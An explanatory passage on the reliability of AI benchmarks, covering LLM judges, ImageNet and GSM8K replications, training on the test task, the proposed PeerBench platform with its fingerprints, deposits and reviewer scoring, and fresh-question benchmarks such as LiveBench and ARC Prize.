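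Without any human labels, a judge can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose it answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and uses its own answers as the key. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, while Model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. The judge marks the extra right answers wrong and the models' wrong answers right, because those match its own. A scores 95 and B scores 85, although A answered only 85 questions correctly and B answered 95.

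### Where checking is easier than doing

The limit doesn't apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A mathematical proof may take years to find, but a computer can check every step if the proof is written in a formal language such as Lean. Neither the writing style nor the family of the model that produced the proof affects the result. People still need to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

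A developer can run a program and see whether it sorts a list correctly without knowing who wrote it. The tests still have to be good, and some in SWE-bench Verified weren't. *Agent-as-a-Judge* surveys AI judges that make explicit checks before giving a grade. Such a judge might run the code or look up a cited paper, and a person can repeat the check if the verdict seems doubtful.

Newer LLM judges have also become much better at recognising correct answers. Norman and colleagues compared judges on MT-Bench, where the standard is what human experts preferred, and JudgeBench, where it is objective correctness:

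| Judge | Released | Agreement with human preferences | Agreement on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 83% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 84% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 84% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 85% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 85% | 96% |

GPT-4o scored not far above the 50% expected from guessing on JudgeBench, while two of the 2026 judges made few mistakes. JudgeBench was public before developers released those two models, so contamination may have raised their scores. Judges made almost no progress in two years at matching human preferences. The preference figures leave out pairs that people called a tie, and counting those pairs would lower the figures considerably.

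Better judges may not raise the preference figures much, because people disagree too. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that many grading instructions have more than one valid interpretation. If two doctors could reasonably prefer different answers, a judge that disagrees with the recorded choice hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

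AI agents can also help find faulty test items, as they did in OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro. Discovering that a hidden test contradicts the instructions can take hours, but a human reviewer can confirm it in a minute. If the agent is wrong, the reviewer loses some time without any model's score changing.

### Choosing a judge

For open-ended answers, Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from different model families. If all eight of their judges had an equal vote, a model's preference for its own answer would move that answer by only about 0.15 places on average. Models with no judge on the panel would not get this small advantage, so excluding a model's own family when grading it would be fairer. A panel can't remove errors that all its members share, and *FUSE* cautions that LLM judges may agree with each other but not with experts.

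A judge can also lose its value once developers learn which answers it rates highly. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* describes search systems that use an AI model to choose their results and are then graded by a similar model. Their scores can rise because they have learned to imitate the judge. The same could happen to a chatbot if its developer used a benchmark's judge to reward answers during training.

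A model can properly grade another if it checks something that people or a program can confirm, such as a calculation or a quotation. It can also grade open-ended work by clearly weaker models, provided it is unrelated to them and people have measured its errors on each model's answers. A new model's medical advice or legal reasoning is harder to grade because the best available judge may be no better than the model. If so, the evaluator still has to pay experts for at least half the labels it would need without a judge.

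## ImageNet and GSM8K with fresh questions

Most of the faults described so far distort a model's score. Distorted scores can still be useful if better models score higher, and researchers have tested whether they do by writing new questions for famous old benchmarks. The results are the best answer to the argument against benchmarks in "Benchmarking Is Broken", but they support only some uses of a benchmark.

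### A second ImageNet

In the ImageNet test, a model must name what a photograph shows, choosing from 1,000 categories that include many dog breeds. By 2019 researchers had been tuning their models against the same public test images for almost ten years. If this tuning had only fitted the models to quirks of those images, the newest models' accuracy should have fallen the most on photographs nobody had used before.

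Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set by following the original recipe as closely as they could:

1. They collected photographs from Flickr, the image-hosting site that ImageNet's builders had used, and took only those uploaded in a similar period.
2. They showed paid online workers grids of 48 photographs and asked which ones belonged to a given category. At least ten workers judged each photograph.
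3. They hid some original ImageNet pictures in the grids, to see how often workers selected those.
4. For each category they chose ten new photographs that workers had selected about as often as the originals, then removed mislabelled ones by hand.

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new images, but the order of the models hardly changed:

| Model | Original images | New images | Change in rank |
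|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet Large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1st to 3rd |
| NASNet-A Large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4th to 1st |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21st, unchanged |
| Inception v3 | 78.0% | 66.1% | 23rd to 24th |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43rd to 44th |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64th, unchanged |

The loss was equivalent to about five years of progress. On a more lenient measure, which gives a model five guesses per picture, the best model of 2018 scored 90% on the new images, about the same as the best model of 2013 had scored on the old ones. But the better models lost slightly less than the others. A straight line fits the results well:

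new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Each point that researchers had gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. If they had mainly been fitting their models to the old pictures, each point would have corresponded to less than one. Recht and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images, where each point gained on the old test corresponded to 1.7 on the new one.

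The new photographs were probably just harder. The team made two more test sets from the same pool, using photographs that workers had selected more often. Average accuracy was 12 points below the original on the main new set, 3 points below it on one of the additional sets, and 2 points above it on the other. All three sets had correct labels. The 14-point spread between them was about as wide as the range among nearly all the neural networks the team tested that were newer than AlexNet. An ImageNet score therefore depends heavily on small decisions by the people who pick the photographs.

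The experiment can't rule out overfitting that inflated all the scores by a similar amount over years of tuning, because the models would still have ranked in the same order. To detect that, ImageNet's builders would have had to withhold some of the original pictures from the start.

### How a harder test can keep the order

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why this can happen. Give each model a skill *s*, and suppose that the difficulty of the pictures follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². If the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between skill and difficulty, in the particular way they assume, then

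accuracy = Φ((*s* − *μ*) / √(*σ*² + 1))

where Φ is the normal probability function used earlier for Arena's scores. Take two models with skills of 1.5 and 1.0, and a test where *μ* is 0 and *σ* is 1. They score 86% and 76%. On a harder test, where *μ* is 0.5, they score 76% and 64%. Both fall, the weaker one falls further, and no change in difficulty can ever put the weaker one ahead.

Recht and colleagues don't present this as the true explanation. It assumes that one kind of skill matters for every image, and that a model is equally skilled on familiar and new images. The second assumption was fairly safe for ImageNet, because researchers normally trained their models on one fixed set of images.

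Rankings have also stayed the same under much bigger changes than a new batch of photographs. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt describes ImageNot, a dataset that researchers filled with noisy material from the web and made as unlike ImageNet as possible in everything but size. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt concludes that science benefits from benchmarks mainly through their rankings, not their scores.

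Hardt considers benchmarks "fundamentally broken" but fixable, according to the introduction to Quanta Magazine's October 2026 interview. The essay accepts the usual complaints about gaming, bias and poorly paid labelling work. But Hardt argues that benchmarks helped the field progress anyway, without any theory that explained why, and that researchers need to find out which conditions made this possible. One of those conditions, a shared training set, no longer holds for language models.

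### New problems for GSM8K

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, ran a similar experiment on language models. The team, from Scale AI, commissioned 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, to match GSM8K, the set of school word problems. People wrote them without AI, after seeing three GSM8K problems of the target difficulty. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded about a third of the 2,108 drafts because the solver's answer differed from the writer's.

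The new problems seem to match the GSM8K problems well. When 19 people tried to spot the one new problem in a group of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. People working against the clock solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones. Two language models whose training data predates GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

For later models, the results depended on who had made them:

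| Model families | Result on the new problems |
|---|---|
| Phi, Mistral | Lower scores for almost every version and size |
| Yi, Xwin, Gemma, CodeLlama | The same pattern, but weaker |
| GPT, Claude, Gemini | Little or no fall, and slightly higher scores for some Claude models |

The largest fall was 8 points. For a model that scores around 80%, the standard error of the difference between the two tests is about 1.6 points, so chance could explain a fall of 2 or 3 points but not 8. Even the affected models had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model 25 times its size.

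Memorisation was probably only part of the cause. Scores tended to fall further for models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's wording, which is a sign that the test might have been in their training data, but the correlation was weak at 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops, yet showed little sign of having been trained on the questions. The Llemma models' scores hardly fell at all, even though their training data included a few GSM8K problems. Zhang, Da and colleagues suggest that some developers trained on similar exercises, or used GSM8K to choose which version of a model to release.

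Scale AI had a stake in the subject, since it launched its own private leaderboards the same month. Testing closed models also required sending the new problems to their developers. But the study's main finding about those models was that GSM8K had measured them fairly.

### Equal and unequal falls

On ImageNet every model fell by a similar amount. On GSM8K some fell and others didn't, and this can change the order. Suppose Heron, Egret and Plover take the railway enthusiasts' test, and then a fresh version of it:

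| Model | Old test | Fresh test, equal fall | Fresh test, unequal fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 85% | 75% | 71% |
| Egret | 80% | 70% | 76% |
| Plover | 74% | 64% | 72% |

In the first case, the new timetables are harder to read and all three models lose 10 points. Heron stays first, so anyone who bought it for its rank made the right choice. In the second, Heron's developer had trained it on 50,000 similar exercises. Heron loses 14 points, Egret 4 and Plover 2, and Heron drops from first to last. Two models change places when the higher-ranked one loses more points than the other and the difference is larger than the original gap between them. Leaderboard readers can see that gap but not how many points each model would lose on new questions.

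The best models had passed 95% on GSM8K by June 2024, which leaves too little room to compare their successors. Two studies from 2026 found different effects when they corrected other benchmark results. Alibaba's corrections to Humanity's Last Exam hardly changed the order of seven models, but *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* moved Baidu's ERNIE from first to last of four models when it applied its harsh correction for leaked questions. Neither study used new questions, and a corrected answer key can't show whether a model has memorised a sound question.

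*Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) measures how much a ranking depends on which speakers and languages are in the test set. It compares 21 speech-recognition models on recordings in 50 languages, and redraws the test set 5,000 times from those recordings. When only the speakers changed, 201 of the 210 pairs of models kept their order in at least 97.5% of the draws. When the languages changed too, 183 pairs did. The uncertain pairs were never more than four places apart, and the leading model stayed first in 99% of the draws. This supports trusting a benchmark's broad order, but not the order of models ranked close together. But redrawing the same recordings can't show whether a model had trained on them.

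Small differences in ImageNet scores were already hard to interpret. PNASNet and NASNet-A scored 0.4 points apart on the original images but tied on the new ones. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), researchers relabelled the pictures and found that old scores predicted corrected scores well for the weaker half of their models, but less well for the best. Several of the best models matched the corrected labels more often than ImageNet's original labels did. For models this accurate, a higher score on the original labels may only mean that the model has learned to repeat the labelling mistakes.

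### Practising for the exam

A developer's training choices can make a model's score fall further than its rivals' on fresh questions, even if the model never saw the original test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". It includes adding question-and-answer exercises to the training data, or choosing the data by checking which mixture raises benchmark scores. They don't consider it cheating, and think it may be unavoidable. But it makes comparisons unreliable, just as an exam might favour a weaker student who had practised more.

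They compared 56 open models, some trained before November 2023 and some after, around the time developers began to describe such practices. With the same amount of computing for training, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics exercises for GSM8K. The lead shrank to half a point on both, too little to distinguish from zero. The fine-tuning had helped the older models a lot and the newer ones very little, presumably because the newer ones had already been trained on similar material.

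Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, the researchers gave the extra practice to copies of the older models only, and the copies outscored the untouched originals by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. In the second, they gave both groups more practice, and the leads disappeared.

The other experiment changed the format of two benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. These normally score a model by which answer it rates as the most likely continuation of the question, and newer models had no advantage in that format. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as in MMLU, the newer models were well ahead on the same questions. Memorising the questions should have given them a lead in both formats, so they had apparently become better at multiple choice.

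Developers may still have made progress after 2023. The comparison holds computing constant, and the newer models were better at answering the questions people gave them. For someone who wants help with arithmetic today, it matters little that an older model could have learned it too.

### The same preparation for every model

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose their adjustment as a general remedy. Before a test, the evaluator fine-tunes every model on the same relevant material, so that none has an advantage from earlier practice. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) applies this method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models.

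They measured how closely different benchmarks agree on which models are better. They used Kendall's *τ*, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Benchmarks compared | *τ* without preparation | *τ* with equal preparation |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
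| The two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Nine language-understanding benchmarks | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, with the others | 0.23 | 0.74 |

Ignoring ties, a *τ* of 0.52 means that two benchmarks disagree about the order of 24% of model pairs, and 0.76 means that they disagree about 12%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Zhang (2026) writes on a personal website that, without preparation, a company might choose one model based on MMLU scores and a different one based on ARC-Challenge scores.

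Better agreement would also help with combined leaderboards, which Hardt's essay criticises separately. Adding weak models to a leaderboard that covers many tasks can change the order at the top. Suppose one model, Heron, beats another, Egret, on two tasks and loses on a third. Heron's average rank is 1.33 and Egret's is 1.67. Then two weak models join. They come last on the first two tasks but finish between Egret and Heron on the third. Heron's average becomes 2, Egret's stays at 1.67, and Egret takes the lead although neither model has changed. This can't happen if all the tasks produce the same order. Averaging scores instead of ranks would also prevent it, but would give more influence to tasks on which scores vary widely.

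Agreement between benchmarks doesn't prove that they are right. After the preparation, a single underlying factor, which Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt call model potential, accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. Heavy practice might also have erased real differences that a buyer would want to know about, such as one developer's better mathematics data. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and rankings of such different models are more likely to agree than rankings of five leading ones. The researchers also left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning behaved oddly, for example by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. Leaving them out probably makes the remedy look more dependable than it is.

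*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) warns that on reasoning tasks the ranking can depend more on the choice of practice data than on the models. MMLU's practice set, for instance, focuses on reading comprehension, while the test covers general knowledge. In fields such as medicine, experts would have to write the practice questions. The paper proposes a version that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and needs no separate practice set.

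An outsider must also be able to fine-tune the models, which rules out many of the commercial ones that top the leaderboards. Equal preparation is most useful to a company that plans to adapt an open model to its own work. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt accept that a person who will use a chatbot without adapting it needs the ordinary score.

### Commercial pressure

Researchers competed heavily on ImageNet and its ranking held up, so competition alone doesn't ruin a ranking. But Recht and colleagues could run their experiment because researchers had published their models' code and used the same training images. Developers of commercial language models usually keep their training data secret, and they have more to gain from high scores. Hardt observes that chief executives now quote MMLU scores to shareholders.

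The GSM1k study gives some idea of what happens when a leaderboard position becomes the goal. Zhang, Da and colleagues tested famous models and several little-known ones from near the top of a public leaderboard for open models. Many of the little-known models did much worse on the new problems. The well-known commercial models did not, so strong incentives don't always produce this result, and a good reputation may be worth more to a large company than a few points. The study covered one arithmetic test in 2024, so it is weak evidence about coding tests such as SWE-bench Verified, where three companies' models had memorised some of the answers.

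### Decisions that need a level

Some decisions depend on a model's score rather than its rank. Suppose a law requires extra safeguards for any model that scores at least 78% on a test of dangerous skills, and the scores are those in the table above. Heron and Egret would need safeguards under the old test, but no model would under the fresh test if all scores fell equally. The ranking is the same in both cases, so the regulator can't use it to decide which result to believe.

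Stanford AIMS Lab treats the ImageNet result as proof that a benchmark can still rank models in the right order when their absolute scores don't hold up, but not that benchmarks generally will. It also points out that a developer that trusts a misleading score during training wastes some of its own time and money, whereas the public is harmed if a regulator approves an unsafe system because of one. A business can try a product on a small scale before relying on it, but a regulator often has to decide from the evidence it already has, while developers work to meet whatever threshold the rule sets.

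Fresh questions would stop a developer from passing a test by memorising the answers, but they wouldn't show what the passing score should be. Recht and colleagues changed average accuracy by 14 points just by choosing different photographs, all correctly labelled. A safety threshold needs separate evidence that connects a score on a particular version of the test to what a model can do outside it. The threshold should probably also account for fine-tuning, because anyone who wants to misuse an open model can fine-tune it first.

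## PeerBench: a proposal for secret, supervised tests

Recht and colleagues needed a whole research project to collect new photographs for ImageNet, and Scale AI paid people to write 1,205 new arithmetic problems. In "Benchmarking Is Broken", Wohnig and colleagues propose PeerBench, a platform that would produce new questions routinely. Many contributors would write secret tests, use them for a limited time and then publish them for anyone to inspect.

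Two versions of the paper describe the platform differently. In the continuous version, the platform keeps a pool of live tests, can score a new model at any time, and uses exact formulas for its scores. In the monthly version, it works in rounds of about a month, with new tests in each. This version leaves most of the scoring to future work but has more checks against cheating.

### From a secret test to a score

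A test in the continuous version goes through five stages:

1. A contributor writes questions and a scoring rule, keeps them private, and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of them.
2. Registered models answer the questions, and the scoring rule gives each model a score.
3. At least three reviewers rate the quality of the test.
4. A central server combines the ratings with the contributor's reputation to get a weight, which determines how much the test counts towards each model's total.
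5. As new tests arrive, the server retires the oldest or lowest-weighted ones and publishes them.

In the monthly version, contributors review one another's tests, but each contributor writes their own questions, puts them to the models and grades the answers. The same combination of jobs let Heron's developer inflate its score in the railway example.

The monthly version relies on an audit to catch contributors who abuse this. Contributors must publish fingerprints of both the questions and the models' answers. A public source of random numbers then selects some questions for each contributor to reveal, so nobody can prepare only the ones that others will check. The other contributors check the revealed questions against the fingerprints and test the models on them again. A large mismatch leads to an investigation. At the end of the round, contributors publish everything and never use those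 questions for scoring again.

If the railway enthusiasts falsify Heron's answers to four of their forty questions and the draw selects ten, there is about a 70% chance that it includes at least one false answer. Wohnig and colleagues don't specify how many questions a contributor must reveal. On six of the forty questions, Heron is right only about half the time, so even an honest record would differ from a rerun on about three questions, and a mismatch doesn't prove fraud.

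### What a fingerprint proves

To make a fingerprint, the contributor uses a hash function, a calculation that turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, but a tiny change gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into a string that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second text that gives the same string.

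Publishing the string commits contributors to a test without revealing it. When the railway enthusiasts publish their questions a month later, anyone can repeat the calculation. If the strings match, the enthusiasts can't have replaced any questions after seeing how Heron did.

Short texts need extra protection. If the enthusiasts published a fingerprint of "09:42" alone, anyone could calculate the fingerprints of all 1,440 times of day and find the match. The usual solution is to add a long random string to the text before calculating the fingerprint, and reveal both later.

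A fingerprint also doesn't prevent a contributor from committing to ten tests and revealing only the one with the most convenient result. The monthly version requires contributors to publish all their tests, so others would notice if one were missing.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because one of the enthusiasts could email the questions to Heron's developer before the test and the fingerprint would still match. Wohnig and colleagues say their design makes training on the questions infeasible "if the validator behaves honestly", where "validator" is their word for a contributor in the monthly version. To catch dishonest contributors, they would compare a model's scores on different contributors' tests. A proven leak would lead to disqualification.

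This comparison would miss a modest leak. If Heron's developer learned the answers to four questions that Heron would otherwise fail, Heron's score on the forty-question test would rise by 10 points. A difference that size could also come from chance, since the standard error is 6.6 points, or from models' real strengths and weaknesses in different subjects.

### How much each test counts

The continuous version calculates the weight *w* of a test from its quality *q*, which runs from −1 to 2, and its contributor's reputation *r*:

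*w* = max{0, 0.7*q* + 0.3 × min(2, *r*/100)}

Reputation above 200 adds nothing more, and the weight can't fall below zero. A model's total is the weighted average of its scores *s* on all the tests:

model score = Σ*wᵢsᵢ* / Σ*wᵢ*

For a model that has taken three tests, the calculation looks like this:

| Test | Quality | Contributor's reputation | Weight | Model's score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
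| A | 1.8 | 150 | 1.71 | 0.6 | 1.026 |
| B | 1.0 | 50 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.680 |
| C | −0.5 | 200 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| Total | | | 2.81 | | 1.731 |

The model's total is 1.731/2.81, or about 0.62. Without Test C, which reviewers rated below zero, it would be 0.67. Test C counts because its contributor's reputation adds 0.6 to its weight. Any test from this contributor will count unless its quality rating is below about −0.86, whereas a test from a newcomer with no reputation needs one above zero.

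The formula limits the damage by capping the value of reputation, and the server retires tests with low weights first, but Test C still counts toward the total while it is live. The simplest fix would be to give zero weight to any test with a negative rating, whoever wrote it.

In *Designing an optimal reputation & weighting system for PeerBench*, a post on PeerBench's GitHub discussion forum, mistrz-g lists ten risks, including the possibility that the fixed split between quality and reputation is brittle. mistrz-g asks whether a different formula, perhaps with a cap on each participant's influence, would work better.

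The formulas also reward volume, another weakness that a cap would help with. A contributor's score is the sum of the quality ratings of all their tests, plus bonuses. Without bonuses, twenty mediocre tests rated 0.2 each earn 4 points, while two excellent tests rated 1.8 each earn only 3.6.

The number of tests affects the models' scores even more. If both contributors have a reputation of 200, each mediocre test has a weight of 0.74 and each excellent one 1.86. The twenty mediocre tests then have a combined weight of 14.8, four times that of the two excellent ones. Tests that reviewers rate below zero reduce a contributor's score, but that doesn't discourage contributors from submitting many mediocre ones. mistrz-g also expects contributors to favour easy tests that reviewers will readily agree on.

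### Reviewers and the consensus

In the continuous version, a reviewer's score is the Pearson correlation between their ratings *a* and the tests' final quality scores *q*:

reviewer score = Σ(*aᵢ* − *ā*)(*qᵢ* − *q̄*) / √(Σ(*aᵢ* − *ā*)² × Σ(*qᵢ* − *q̄*)²)

Here *ā* and *q̄* are averages. The score is 1 if the reviewer's ratings rise and fall exactly in line with the final scores, and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

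Suppose three people review the same five tests, along with many others, and only one of them notices that most of the answer key for Test 5 is wrong:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Reviewer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final quality | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | |
| Reviewer who matches the consensus | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| Reviewer who finds the errors | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | −1.0 | 0.08 |
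| Reviewer who is one point too harsh | 0.5 | 0.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |

The reviewer who did the best work gets by far the lowest score. This is realistic, because the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam found cases where one reviewer knew a crucial fact that the others had missed. The harsh reviewer gets full marks, because correlation ignores a constant difference in scores. If only three people reviewed a test and the server took a simple average, the harsh reviewer would lower the test's quality by a third of a point and its weight by up to 0.23.

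The monthly version also judges reviewers by how close their ratings come to the final rating. Reviewers with good reputations get more influence over later ratings, which strengthens the majority's existing view. A participant whose reputation falls too far can lose their place and their deposit, so reviewers could be penalized for honestly disagreeing with the majority, even when they are right.

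Wohnig and colleagues would publish retired tests, so someone might eventually find the errors in Test 5. But the reviewer-score formula doesn't account for later discoveries. The platform could give reviewers a better incentive by mixing in tests with known faults and rewarding reviewers who find the faults. Recht and colleagues similarly hid original ImageNet pictures among the new ones to check their workers.

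A group with several accounts could also fake a consensus. If it controlled one in five reviewers and the server picked three at random for each test, the group would have a majority on about 10% of tests. The monthly version requires proof of identity, such as an email address at an institution, which makes fake accounts harder to create. Real people could still collude, and registration doesn't include a declaration of commercial ties.

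### Deposits

Participants who write or review tests must also put down a deposit, which the platform can confiscate for misconduct, a penalty known in blockchain systems as "slashing". The deposit gives anonymous or distant participants something to lose, whereas an employer or exam board would rely on a contract.

Wohnig and colleagues don't specify the size of the deposit, and no amount would suit everyone. If a developer offered a contributor $10,000 for an early copy of a test, and the contributor had a 20% chance of getting caught, the deposit would have to exceed $50,000 for the expected loss to outweigh the bribe. Few graduate students could afford that. A $500 deposit would keep out people who submit junk, but it wouldn't deter anyone with a commercial interest in the ranking. mistrz-g likewise warns that deposits could burden small participants most.

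The rules for confiscating a deposit matter as much as its size. Some offences are easy to prove, such as publishing a test that doesn't match its fingerprint, but leaks usually aren't, and an unusual rating may be honest. "Benchmarking Is Broken" criticises current AI tests for having no appeals process, but the workflow for PeerBench's monthly version doesn't include one either.

### Developers who host their own models

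The prototype lacks the sealed environment the paper calls for. Developers instead provide an "endpoint", an internet address where their model answers questions, so they can record every question that arrives. mistrz-g points out this risk and complains that the paper mentions sealed environments without explaining how to build them.

In the continuous version, a developer could enter a small model in March, collect the live questions, and train a better model on them for April. The monthly version prevents this by using each question for only one round. A developer could still study old rounds to learn what kind of question to expect, as the railway developer did with its 50,000 exercises.

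The monthly version accepts only models that developers released before contributors began to write the questions. But a developer could connect the endpoint to a newer model, or give the tested model more computing power than ordinary customers get. Repeating the revealed questions wouldn't necessarily expose this, because they would go to the same endpoint. Testing through the developer's ordinary public service would make special treatment harder, as long as the developer couldn't recognise the examiner's account.

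Wohnig and colleagues suggest that developers could submit their models in containers, which are software packages that run on someone else's computers. The paper doesn't show that any leading developer would agree to this.

### Immediate or simultaneous tests

The two versions of PeerBench handle timing differently. A developer with a new model wants a score at once, and the continuous version can provide one from whatever tests are live. But the pool changes, so models that arrive at different times take different tests. Suppose Heron takes Tests A and B in March. By September the server has replaced Test A with the harder Test C, and a rival called Egret takes B and C:

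| Model | Test A | Test B | Test C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 80% | 70% | | 75% |
| Egret | | 72% | 60% | 66% |

Heron leads by nine points, although Egret did better on the only test they both took. The score adjustment that Wohnig and colleagues propose could correct this if enough models had taken overlapping tests. They also suggest giving scores less weight as they age, but that wouldn't correct for difficulty and could penalise Heron just for arriving first.

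In the monthly version, all eligible models take the same tests in the same round, which avoids this problem within a round. However, a model released just after contributors start writing questions could face a delay of up to about two months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a model's final score could arrive after the company has released a newer one.

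PeerBench's designers also suggest a compromise, in which models are scored on some questions immediately and on others during a fixed testing period. This would work well if the platform clearly labelled the immediate score as provisional. It would also require more good questions, since developers could see those used for immediate scoring before the fixed period began.

### LiveBench and LiveCodeBench

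Other benchmarks already renew their questions without deposits or reputation scores. LiveBench has done so since 2024. It covers mathematics, reasoning, data analysis, language, coding and following instructions, and takes some of its questions from recently released datasets. According to *LiveBench*, the questions change completely every six months, and the team delays publishing the newest ones. Wohnig and colleagues describe the updates as monthly. Both descriptions can be true if the team replaces about a sixth of the questions each month.

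LiveBench uses only questions with objective answers that a program can check, which avoids arguments about graders. The monthly version of PeerBench would also allow subjective tasks, which contributors would grade by vote after the questions became public. It could test more kinds of work, but the votes would measure preference, as they do on Chatbot Arena.

Each LiveBench release has a fixed set of tasks, according to Epoch AI's *live bench*, so a reader can compare models fairly within a release. Comparing scores from different releases has the same problem as comparing Heron's and Egret's scores, unless the team reruns the older model on the new questions.

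systems-analysis.ru's *LiveCodeBench* explains that the benchmark collects recent problems from three programming-contest websites and records each contest's date. An evaluator can then test a model only on problems that appeared after the end of its training data. To compare two models, the evaluator can use problems that appeared after the end of both models' training data. The 2023 check of GPT-4 on Codeforces problems used the same logic.

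The method depends on developers reporting an accurate end date that covers later stages of training. It also leaves few problems for testing the newest models. If only forty are recent enough, the score of a model that solves about three-quarters of them has a standard error of around seven percentage points.

| | LiveBench | LiveCodeBench | PeerBench, monthly version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the questions | One research team | Programming contests | Many contributors |
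| How the test stays fresh | Complete replacement every six months | New problems, which evaluators select by date | New tests each round |
| What stays secret | The newest questions, for a time | Nothing after the contest | All questions until models have answered them, and most until the round ends |

PeerBench's monthly rounds would give developers less time to exploit test material they had seen than LiveBench's six-month cycle does. Random audits and fingerprints would also let outsiders check more of the process. Wohnig and colleagues fairly criticise LiveBench for depending on a single team's goodwill, but PeerBench would depend on a central server that schedules reviews, updates reputations and publishes the ranking. Whoever runs that server could favour a model by choosing friendly reviewers, unless outsiders could check the reviewer assignments.

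PeerBench also needs a steady supply of volunteers or money. Humanity's Last Exam offered its question writers a $500,000 prize fund, and many answers were still wrong. PeerBench would have to recruit capable writers and reviewers every month while asking them to risk a deposit. Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge that good tests are hard to write, and suggest keeping some questions secret after a round so that contributors can use them again. Reusing questions would save work, but it would give up the monthly version's best protection against developers who record them.

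### Who runs PeerBench and who uses it

Forest AI, which employs two of the paper's authors, lists PeerBench as "Live", and the paper links to a working prototype. Neither the paper nor the company's home page gives the number of tests, reviewers or models on the platform, so there's no good evidence that it has many users.

Pkg Stats' *peerbench SDK* lists a kit for building benchmarks, at version 0.0.12, with 426 downloads over an unspecified period. Automated systems also download packages like this, so the number of users may be much smaller. The GitHub post about the design's ten risks had received no replies by March 2026.

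The kit stores questions, sends them to models, and records answers and scores. It can reach models in several ways, including through OpenRouter, a commercial service that passes requests on to many developers' models. Secret questions sent this way would go through at least one outside company. The kit can grade answers with a program or an LLM judge. Its documentation doesn't mention the fingerprints, deposits or peer review described in the paper, although these could be part of the platform's other software.

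Neither the paper nor the company's home page says who pays for PeerBench, though Forest AI may be supporting it.

The deposits resemble those in an apparently related blockchain network, also called Forest AI. Forest Protocols' *forest AI* describes a marketplace where companies sell AI services and validators earn tokens for checking their quality. Participants who try to cheat can lose their deposits, and the network takes a commission on sales. The page doesn't mention PeerBench, and the paper doesn't say that PeerBench would use the network's token. If PeerBench did use it, the value of contributors' deposits would depend on the token's price, and token holders would have a financial interest in the platform's success.

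## Outside organisations that run the benchmarks

PeerBench has few known users so far, but two organisations already test most of the leading models themselves. ARC Prize, a non-profit, writes its own puzzles and keeps the most important ones secret. Artificial Analysis, a company, runs its own tests and other people's and combines the results into an index. A developer can't give its model extra attempts on these tests or report the best of five runs. But both organisations must decide how to run each model, and both take money from developers.

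### How ARC Prize tests a model

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, founded the ARC Prize Foundation with Mike Knoop in 2024. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a model studies a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple games without instructions. The model has to discover the goal by playing, and is scored on how many moves it needs compared with people. To set the human baseline, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, then took the median number of moves among those who finished each level, according to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

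ARC Prize divides its tasks into three groups:

- public tasks, which anyone can download and practise on
- semi-private tasks, which it uses to rank commercial models
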